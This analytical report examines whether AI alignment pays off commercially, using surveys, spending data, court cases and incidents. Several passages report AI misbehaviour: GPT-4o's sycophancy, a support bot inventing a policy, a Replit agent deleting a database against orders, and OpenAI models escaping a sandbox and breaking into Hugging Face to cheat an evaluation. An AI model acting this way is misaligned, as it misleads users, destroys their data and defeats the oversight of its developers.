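Anthropic has published something close to a first snapshot of the risk and autonomy of agents' actions. It had Claude score actions from 1 to 10 on each, then averaged the scores for similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Few kinds of action scored high on both. We would expect this under claim 2 if customers give agents less autonomy when more is at stake.

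The scores are rough, however. Claude gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a risk score of only 2.2, which may be too low given that traders can lose money. The riskiest actions on the list, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic thinks many actions of this kind were security tests. A single snapshot also cannot show whether customers became stricter as models improved.

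Anthropic's rollout of auto mode is slight evidence of how sellers see their customers. In August it left the feature optional for large businesses so their administrators could review the change first, and it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it planned to make auto mode the default for those businesses too within about a month.

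## Surveys and sales: what business customers say and what they buy

Most of the evidence on agents in daily use comes from programmers, so surveys of other businesses are useful. One of the largest is by Sinch (2026), a Swedish company that sells businesses systems for messaging and calling customers. In January and February it surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers at large companies in ten countries. It announced that 74 per cent of companies had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicated with customers, and that 98 per cent were increasing their investment in such systems.

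In the survey reported in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), respondents said whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", and why.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, it exposed personal data | 30.7% |
| Yes, hallucination or a risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, lack of auditability | 16.8% |
| Yes, another governance reason | 5.9% |
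| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3% |

Most of these are failures of security or reliability. An agent that gives one customer's address to another, for example, has probably made a mistake. Lack of auditability is the answer most closely related to alignment, because it suggests that about one in six companies gave up an agent when they couldn't find out why something had gone wrong.

The 74 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, partly because it covers only companies that had put an agent into service. In the full sample, 62 per cent of companies had an agent running. If the figure refers to those companies, about 46 per cent of the whole sample had withdrawn an agent. The figure also includes any company that had withdrawn even one agent at any time. A company with ten agents, each with an independent 13 per cent chance of being withdrawn, has a 75 per cent chance of withdrawing at least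 one.

Among companies that called their safeguards fully mature, 81 per cent had withdrawn an agent. Sinch thinks the most likely reason is that better monitoring reveals failures other companies miss. That would support the business case, because it would mean companies act on faults once they can see them. But companies with mature safeguards may have run more agents for longer, or built the safeguards after a bad experience.

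Daniel Morris, Sinch's product chief, also argued that if governance were the answer, the most mature teams would withdraw fewer agents. This conflicts with the company's own explanation, because if more withdrawals are a sign of better monitoring, they don't show that governance has failed. Morris blamed inadequate communications infrastructure, which is what Sinch sells.

Companies that withdrew an agent rarely gave up on AI. Two per cent of companies weren't raising their investment, so even if all of them had withdrawn an agent, at least 95 per cent of the companies that withdrew one were still spending more. More companies said they were investing in trust, security and compliance (76 per cent) than in AI development itself (63 per cent). So companies pay to avoid failures, as claim 1 predicts, but much of what they buy is protection around the model rather than a better-behaved model.

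### What vendor surveys can show

Another AI vendor, Kore.ai, which sells software for building agents, reported similar trouble after surveying more than 400 IT leaders whose companies were running agents. According to IT Brew, 72 per cent said that agents were operating with unmanaged risk, 93 per cent said that reversing agents' improper actions had cost significant money, and 28 per cent had lost customers after an agent failed.

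Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI, paid for a Harris Poll of 812 senior data executives at very large companies in August 2025. Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports that 86 per cent said AI had become part of daily operations and 95 per cent said they lacked full visibility into its decisions. According to DIGIT, 58 per cent of US respondents had delayed or blocked an AI agent in the past year, compared with 43 per cent in the UK.

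The finding in Cawley (2026), *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, also came from Dataiku. "Gone rogue" could describe anything from a wrong refund to an agent that ignored its instructions. National figures can also rest on small samples. When Dataiku surveyed 600 chief information officers last winter, only 75 were from the UK, according to IT Brief New Zealand (2026). A sample of 75 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so a small majority in the sample could be a minority in the wider population.

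A sponsor can get a result that suits it without inventing answers, because it chooses the question, the respondents and the headline number. Sinch chose its respondents well. It recruited them through an independent panel instead of asking its own customers, and the sample was large enough to keep the sampling error to about 2 points. But the term "governance failure" is vague, and a larger sample doesn't fix that.

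These surveys are decent evidence that trouble with agents is common in large companies. They count companies rather than tasks, so they cannot show how often agents fail. They also don't show what failure rate made a company give up, or distinguish ordinary errors from misalignment.

The research company Gartner sells advice rather than agents, but it presumably sells more advice when clients are worried. Gartner (2026) predicted in May that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem* cites this figure alongside Sinch's, but Gartner's figure is a forecast, not a count of what companies have done.

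### Less trust where more is at stake

Companies say they trust agents less with more important work. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, whose sponsors included Amazon Web Services, 43 per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 per cent kept them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). In a survey of 360 IT leaders that spring, Gartner (2025) found that 75 per cent were piloting or using some form of agent, but only 15 per cent were considering fully autonomous ones.

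This fits claim 2, but only at one point in time, and the surveys that companies answer every year mostly track adoption. Even the adoption rate depends on the definition, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a 2026 McKinsey survey said their organisation regularly used AI for something, while 55.9 per cent of the US businesses that pay their bills through Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for AI in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes a steady rise in use since late 2022, but that is weak evidence about tolerance.

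If agents worked around the clock without people, Sunday would account for about 14 per cent of businesses' weekly AI use, almost the same as any other day. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share in Ramp's data fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

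Agents became much more capable over that period, so the fall mildly supports claim 2. But it may only mean that AI spread from start-ups that work weekends to companies that don't. Also, an employee who is at work while an agent runs may not be checking it. Anthropic's hired testers were at their keyboards when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

### What users complain about

Individual users worry about unreliability much more often than about misalignment. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. One question was whether AI's development could go against what they hoped for or valued. Claude then sorted the answers, and one person could raise several concerns.

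In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy, at 22.3 per cent. Slightly more people complained that AI was too restricted (11.7 per cent) than that it was sycophantic (10.8 per cent). Existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable or misaligned AI, was mentioned by 6.7 per cent.

Lawyers' answers are the most useful for claim 2. People in law, finance, government and healthcare were nearly twice as likely as average to discuss how AI helped or harmed their decisions. Nearly half of lawyers had personally encountered AI's unreliability, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decision-making. This is consistent with the formula for the tolerated failure rate if each success is worth a lot to them.

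The sample included only Claude users, so it left out anyone whom failures had already driven away. The ranking of concerns also depends on who answers and how. In a separate survey, Anthropic asked Americans how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss came first, at 64 per cent, ahead of becoming unable to think for oneself, at 56 per cent.

### What businesses pay for

Purchases are a better guide than complaints to how much failures matter to customers, because complaining is easy. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that customer-service and support teams' share of businesses' AI spending rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Many of Sinch's respondents had withdrawn an agent from this same kind of work. Their withdrawals evidently did not deter other buyers, although the two samples differ and Ramp is not certain that the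 money was spent on chatbots.

Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of spending in October. Many mistakes are therefore easy to catch in the largest market for AI. If AI developers respond to their biggest customers, they will hear more about slow or clumsy coding than about failures in hospitals or courts.

Spending is also concentrated in a small share of companies, but surveys count every company equally. Among businesses in Ramp's data, 1 per cent account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The typical company spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, while the typical company in the top 1 per cent spends about $10,200. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The preferences of a few technology companies may therefore matter more to a developer than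 those of thousands of cautious ones.

### Safety or coding

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was developing AI safely, so Anthropic is the obvious company to look at for evidence that safety sells. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company's IPO in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

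Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before.

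Dario Amodei attributes this success to safety. He argues in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. In Ramp's payment data, the share of business customers paying Anthropic quadrupled in a year to 34.4 per cent in April 2026, overtaking OpenAI's 32.3 per cent (The Decoder, 2026). Ramp has no AI model to sell, but its customers are mostly American, and we can't tell from its figures why any of them chose Anthropic.

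The main rival explanation is that Claude was better at writing code. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes Anthropic's growth to demand for its models and particularly for Claude Code. In June, PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, assessed how durable Anthropic's advantage was and cited a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives most of the credit to Anthropic's early focus on business customers, which would have helped whether or not its models were safer.

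Anthropic's S-1, the disclosure of finances and risks that a company files when it plans to sell shares in the United States, fits the rival explanation better than Amodei's. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in a draft that new model releases drive usage and revenue, and that the returns on safety investment were unclear. Companies word these filings cautiously because shareholders can sue over exaggerations, so Anthropic may believe more in the commercial value of safety than it was willing to state. But it made the claim about new models under the same legal pressure.

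The two explanations overlap, however. To a customer, an agent that rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the billing software is bad at coding, so some of what buyers call quality may be alignment. But the sales record shows no sign that customers paid more for safety they could not notice in their work.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 provide a rough test of why customers buy Claude. If they buy it for its safety, sales should hold up when Anthropic's models fall behind competitors', provided the company's reputation holds up too, but growth should slow if they buy it for its performance.

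Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Quarterly revenue rose by 132 per cent in the first quarter, 144 per cent in the second and 47 per cent in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion in the third quarter after $6.8 billion in the second.

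Mowshowitz blames a "rough patch" in how good Anthropic's models were in practice compared with its rivals'. He writes that users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that the Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Consistent with this account, OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched Astra, according to one of Reuters' sources.

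The Business Standard article *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* notes that a series of hacking incidents by rogue agents had drawn public attention to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Safety worries could therefore also have hurt Anthropic, but if the incidents had driven customers away, OpenAI should have lost customers too.

Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO* lists other possible causes of the slowdown. Anthropic had cut its prices, and two large customers, Meta and Microsoft, were making more use of their own tools. Anthropic had also cut back sales for distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's outputs. Distillation had provided 5 to 7 per cent of revenue. Even if these sales had made up 7 per cent of the second quarter's revenue and then stopped, the rest of the business would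 have grown by only about 58 per cent, so their loss explains little of the slowdown.

Ramp's figures suggest that customers spent less freely without leaving.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying in April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| Businesses paying in October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Growth in spending on tokens in October | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Anthropic kept gaining customers through its difficult period, but spending on its models hardly grew in October. Many businesses buy from both companies. In January, 16 per cent did, according to *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026). By October, at least 28.6 per cent must have done so, because the percentages of businesses buying from each company add up to 85.4, while only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI.

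A business with accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic can move its work to whichever model is better that month. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), Kharazian calls the cost of switching minimal. A reputation for safety might help a developer get onto a company's list of suppliers, and performance might then determine how much the company spends. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it.

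Easy switching also supports the business case, since a customer who catches an agent cheating can switch to a competitor within days. But it makes delaying a release for more safety work riskier, because customers can leave just as quickly for a rival's newer model.

The slowdown counts against the idea that customers stay loyal to the safer company whatever its models are like. It is weaker evidence that they care only about capability. Opus 4.8 led by more than ten points on PitchBook's coding test, but Mowshowitz reports that people disliked it. They must have wanted something the test did not measure, perhaps reliability, obedience, a lower price or a pleasant manner.

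Mowshowitz expects a strong fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5, which he considered clearly the best model available when he wrote. Opus 5.5 also broke out of Anthropic's test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. Customers would therefore be getting a model that was both more capable and better behaved, so even a strong recovery would not show which improvement they were paying for.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

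Anthropic lost a prominent customer, the Pentagon, because of the limits it set on Claude's use. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and gave Anthropic a $200 million contract. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

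The Pentagon would not accept those two. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered its own staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this designation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), and its executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars.

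The Pentagon acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. She held that the law behind it, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not apply to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

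In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Claude had already refused some government requests, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

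Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling stands unless the court agrees to reconsider it.

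Alignment depends on what both the developer and the user intend, and here Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different things. When Claude refused a task, it did what Anthropic had trained it to do, but the Pentagon saw a refusal as a failure like any other, and a potentially disastrous one during an operation. The Pentagon had a great deal at stake and showed the intolerance of unpredictable behaviour described in claim 2, which in this case worked against a safety measure.

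The Pentagon's worry has some basis. Any developer that can train a model to refuse surveillance work can also train it to do other things its customers don't want, and the customers may be unable to tell. A customer that distrusts the developer may therefore see the developer's close control over its models as a threat, whereas the business case assumes that customers will reward it.

Supporters can reply that this was a political fight with an unusual customer, and the California ruling lends that view some weight. Other buyers do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the quarter after the designation, and the entire Pentagon contract was worth less than 2 per cent of that quarter's sales. Some customers may have admired the company's stand, though the share of businesses using its products was already rising quickly before the dispute became public.

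Ordinary businesses also want limits that protect them. The company with the billing software would want its agent to refuse an employee who told it to divert money from invoices, and an airline wants its agent to turn down passengers who ask for refunds they are not owed. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions protected people outside the deal from the customer. A buyer has no commercial reason to pay for that kind of limit, and this customer was prepared to drop its supplier to avoid it.

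## What incidents cost the companies responsible

If misaligned AI sells badly, companies should lose customers, contracts or value when their systems misbehave in public. In well-known cases from 2023 to 2026, most documented losses were small or brief. The two worst setbacks, the collapse of the robotaxi company Cruise and the shutdown of two Anthropic models for every customer, both began with a government order.

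### Faults that users noticed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. This behaviour was misaligned because OpenAI had not intended any of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

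Once everyone had the update, examples of its flattery spread online. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the earlier version a day later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI, and by August the figure was about 700 million. Because the total grew, these figures don't show whether the episode drove any users away.

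Supporters of the business case can point out that OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days and promised to block future launches over such behaviour, even if user tests looked good. But OpenAI's ordinary product tests had favoured that model, and the company might not have withdrawn one whose flattery was less obvious.

But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested at losing a model they found warmer, and within days OpenAI gave it back to paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them campaigned to keep it. Critics thought the version these users missed was too agreeable, as the withdrawn update had been.

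The coding tool Cursor lost some customers in the same month as the GPT-4o update because its support chatbot mistakenly gave users false information. When users who had been logged out after switching devices wrote to customer support, the chatbot, called "Sam", replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Fortune reports that the chatbot had made the policy up. Co-founder Michael Truell corrected the mistake on Reddit and, according to eWeek, later blamed the logouts on a security update.

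The correction took three hours, and some users had already cancelled their subscriptions by then, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that Anysphere, which makes Cursor, offered refunds and began labelling replies written by AI. None of these reports, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, gives the number of cancellations.

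Even an exact count of the customers who left would be hard to interpret, because users who believed Sam were objecting to a rule against working on two machines, which would have annoyed them just as much if a person had written the message. The loss was also small beside Cursor's growth. Its annual revenue had passed $100 million before the incident and passed $500 million by June. Losing customers worth 5 per cent of the earlier figure would have cost Cursor $5 million a year, while it gained about $400 million.

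In a much more serious incident in July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a user's live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was testing the agent in a 12-day experiment and had told it to change nothing. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either invented that answer or not known about the recovery options. The deletion counts as misalignment because it exceeded the agent's permissions, but the false answer may have been an honest error.

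Lemkin asked on X how anyone could use Replit for live work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database", The Stack reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a review, according to NDTV. The company also separated test databases from live ones, improved its tools for undoing changes and built a planning-only mode for the agent.

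These measures limit what a disobedient agent can destroy, but they don't make it more obedient. Still, they seem to have satisfied customers. Less than two months later, investors valued the company at $3 billion, and Lemkin himself kept building apps with its agent.

### Grok and its government contracts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts publicly on his social network, X. In early July 2025, xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had wanted a provocative chatbot but presumably not one that praised Hitler, so this was probably misalignment, caused partly by xAI's own instructions. xAI deleted posts and said it had started blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, according to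 Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

A week after the posts, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling (Brodkin, *Grok's "MechaHitler" meltdown didn't stop xAI from winning $200M military deal*, 2025). The department had probably chosen its suppliers before the posts, so the award shows only that the scandal didn't change its decision. The department told Fortune (2025) that it was "excited to work" with companies like xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the decision in a letter that September (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

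xAI apparently did lose a different deal over the posts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, had planned to offer Grok to government employees alongside other chatbots. It dropped xAI after the posts, according to internal documents obtained by Wired and described in heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*. The Independent reports that staff had already questioned the choice, but officials had insisted on Grok. In late September, the GSA signed an agreement with xAI after all, at 42 cents per agency. The measurable penalty was a delay of some weeks in a deal that brought in almost no money directly.

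In early January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok mostly did what its users asked, so the failure was in xAI's safeguards against misuse. X first limited image generation in public replies to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

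xAI's investors and its biggest government customer did not back away. During the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and the Pentagon said it would put Grok on its networks. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX was worth nearly $1.77 trillion after its first day on the stock market in June, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order*, though much of that value came from rockets and satellites.

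The Pentagon kept a supplier whose chatbot had praised Hitler, and two months later it blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits on Claude's use.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise is the only company in these cases that never recovered. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the collision, so this was a reliability failure rather than misalignment.

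Cruise's managers did not tell the public, or clearly tell regulators, that one of the company's robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks after the accident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped operating nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. Federal and state fines came to only about $2 million. In December 2024 General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business, after putting more than $10 billion into the company.

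General Motors blamed the closure on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars a year before the accident, so the suspension may have hastened a closure that would have come anyway. But a company has little chance of catching up with a rival while its own cars are off the road.

That rival was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo has had accidents and recalls too. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and Waymo reported the accident to federal regulators. Less than two weeks later, it announced $16 billion of new funding at a valuation of $126 billion. Its openness may have helped, but the injuries were much less serious than in Cruise's accident, and Waymo had a long safety record to show investors.

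### Two models switched off by government order

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for everyone. It announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

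Officials feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the evidence it had seen revealed only minor flaws that rival models could also find. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic. So the case concerns a disputed weakness in a safeguard, and nobody accused the models of being misaligned.

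The government objected that the model was not restricted enough, but many users had already complained that its safeguards blocked too much. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks, and said that this rule carried "real costs for us with customers".

The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, according to SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*. It also made work for customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of everyone using their AI tools.

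The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring weaknesses in safeguards. RANE (2026) reports that the restored product was slightly worse because an older model, Opus 4.8, took over some routine coding and debugging tasks.

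Anthropic's finances show little damage. The two models were off for the last 18 days of the second quarter, but the company still took in more than $11 billion that quarter. It had projected $10.9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Customers could switch to its other models, which kept running. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and around $1.5 trillion in November.

There was still a risk that the government would do the same again. Anthropic told investors that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

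Roytburg cites reports that the order followed a warning from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells rival models. If so, competition can expose weaknesses that customers would not find. This supports the business case for alignment, although competitors also have reason to exaggerate the weaknesses they report.

### Agents that broke into another company

The clearest case of misalignment occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal security tests, its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They did it to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

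Most of the documented disruption was to OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and put much more computing power into monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on customers' data or its products. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

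OpenAI never intended to sell the model that led the intrusion, so customers had no product to reject, and the company's sales growth reportedly sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra. But the incident shows that misalignment can hurt a company without any customer complaining, because a company racing to release its next model loses valuable time when it has to stop training and investigate. That gives it a selfish reason to prevent such behaviour, at least once the behaviour has caused a crisis. One OpenAI team had seen some warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious those signs were.

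The incident also had political consequences. On 23 July, two members of Congress cited it as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. The incident did not inspire the bill, however. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the intrusion.

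### What share prices show

None of these companies had its own shares on a stock exchange when the incidents happened. For listed companies, economists can estimate the cost of a failure with an event study, which compares the return on a company's shares with the return investors would have expected without the news. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual steps:

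1. Use earlier data to estimate how much the company's shares normally move with the market and with their industry.
2. Apply those estimates to what the market and the industry did on the day of the news, which gives a predicted return.
3. Subtract the predicted return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return.

In symbols,

abnormal return = R − (a + bM + cI),

where R, M and I are the day's returns on the company, the market and the industry, and a, b and c are the estimates from the first step. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

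On 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 per cent, losing about $100 billion in market value, as news spread that an advertisement for its Bard chatbot contained a false claim about a space telescope. The S&P 500 index fell about 1.1 per cent that day and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, about 1.7 per cent. If Alphabet's predicted return is the average of the two, or −1.4 per cent, its abnormal return was −6.3 per cent, a loss of about $82 billion.

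The hallucination may not account for all of Alphabet's $82 billion loss in market value. Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before, and investors may have been worried that Alphabet was falling behind. An event study cannot separate the effects of two events so close together. Alphabet's shares also recovered in about two months.

Johannesson and colleagues also warn that if news about one company changes its rivals' share prices, it changes the industry index used to predict the company's return. Suppose one company's AI agent deletes a customer's records and investors sell every AI company's shares. The index falls, so the predicted return falls too, and the study underestimates the damage. If investors buy the rivals' shares instead, the study overestimates it.

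*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies lost value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than earlier ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

The larger losses in recent years fit claim 2, because AI became more capable. But losses may also have grown because companies depended on AI more and the press wrote about it more. The ranking suggests that investors care most about failures that make the product worse for its buyer. Unfair treatment often hurts people who are not customers, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software.

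*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 per cent, compared with −0.13 per cent for the financial industry as a whole. But the sample was only five companies, so one company in trouble for other reasons could account for most of the result. For example, if four of them had lost 5 per cent each, a loss of about 85 per cent at the fifth would produce that average.

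Research on cyberattacks is another reason for caution. Earlier studies had found that attacks reduce share prices, but *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no statistically significant effect across the market in data from 2012 to 2022, once it allowed for the extra volatility around such news and for shares' tendency to move together. Estimates for AI failures rest on fewer events and could also shrink after these adjustments. Even a reliable abnormal return measures only how investors reacted. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* describes evidence that investors' reactions to takeover announcements are unrelated to later measures of the value created.

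Investors may also mark down a company's shares for the risk of an AI failure before one happens. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied listed US companies outside the technology industry, using ratings of how well each managed environmental, social and governance risks. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in low-rated companies performed about 4 percentage points worse than shares in high-rated ones. The effect was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. Analysts did not change their profit forecasts, but the price of insuring against a sharp fall in the low-rated companies' shares rose.

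This is evidence that careless users of AI can face a penalty before anything goes wrong, although it concerns privacy and security more than alignment. The penalty didn't last. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, an investor who bought the lowest-rated and bet against the highest-rated would have gained about 55 per cent over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the gain as a reward for bearing the risk of a rare disaster. It could also mean that investors had worried too much about the careless companies.

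### What makes an incident expensive

Famous incidents are a biased sample of AI failures. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues gathered 9,001 AI incidents since 2016 and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. About two-thirds of the records came from a database built from news reports, so a failure that a company settles quietly with one customer will rarely appear there.

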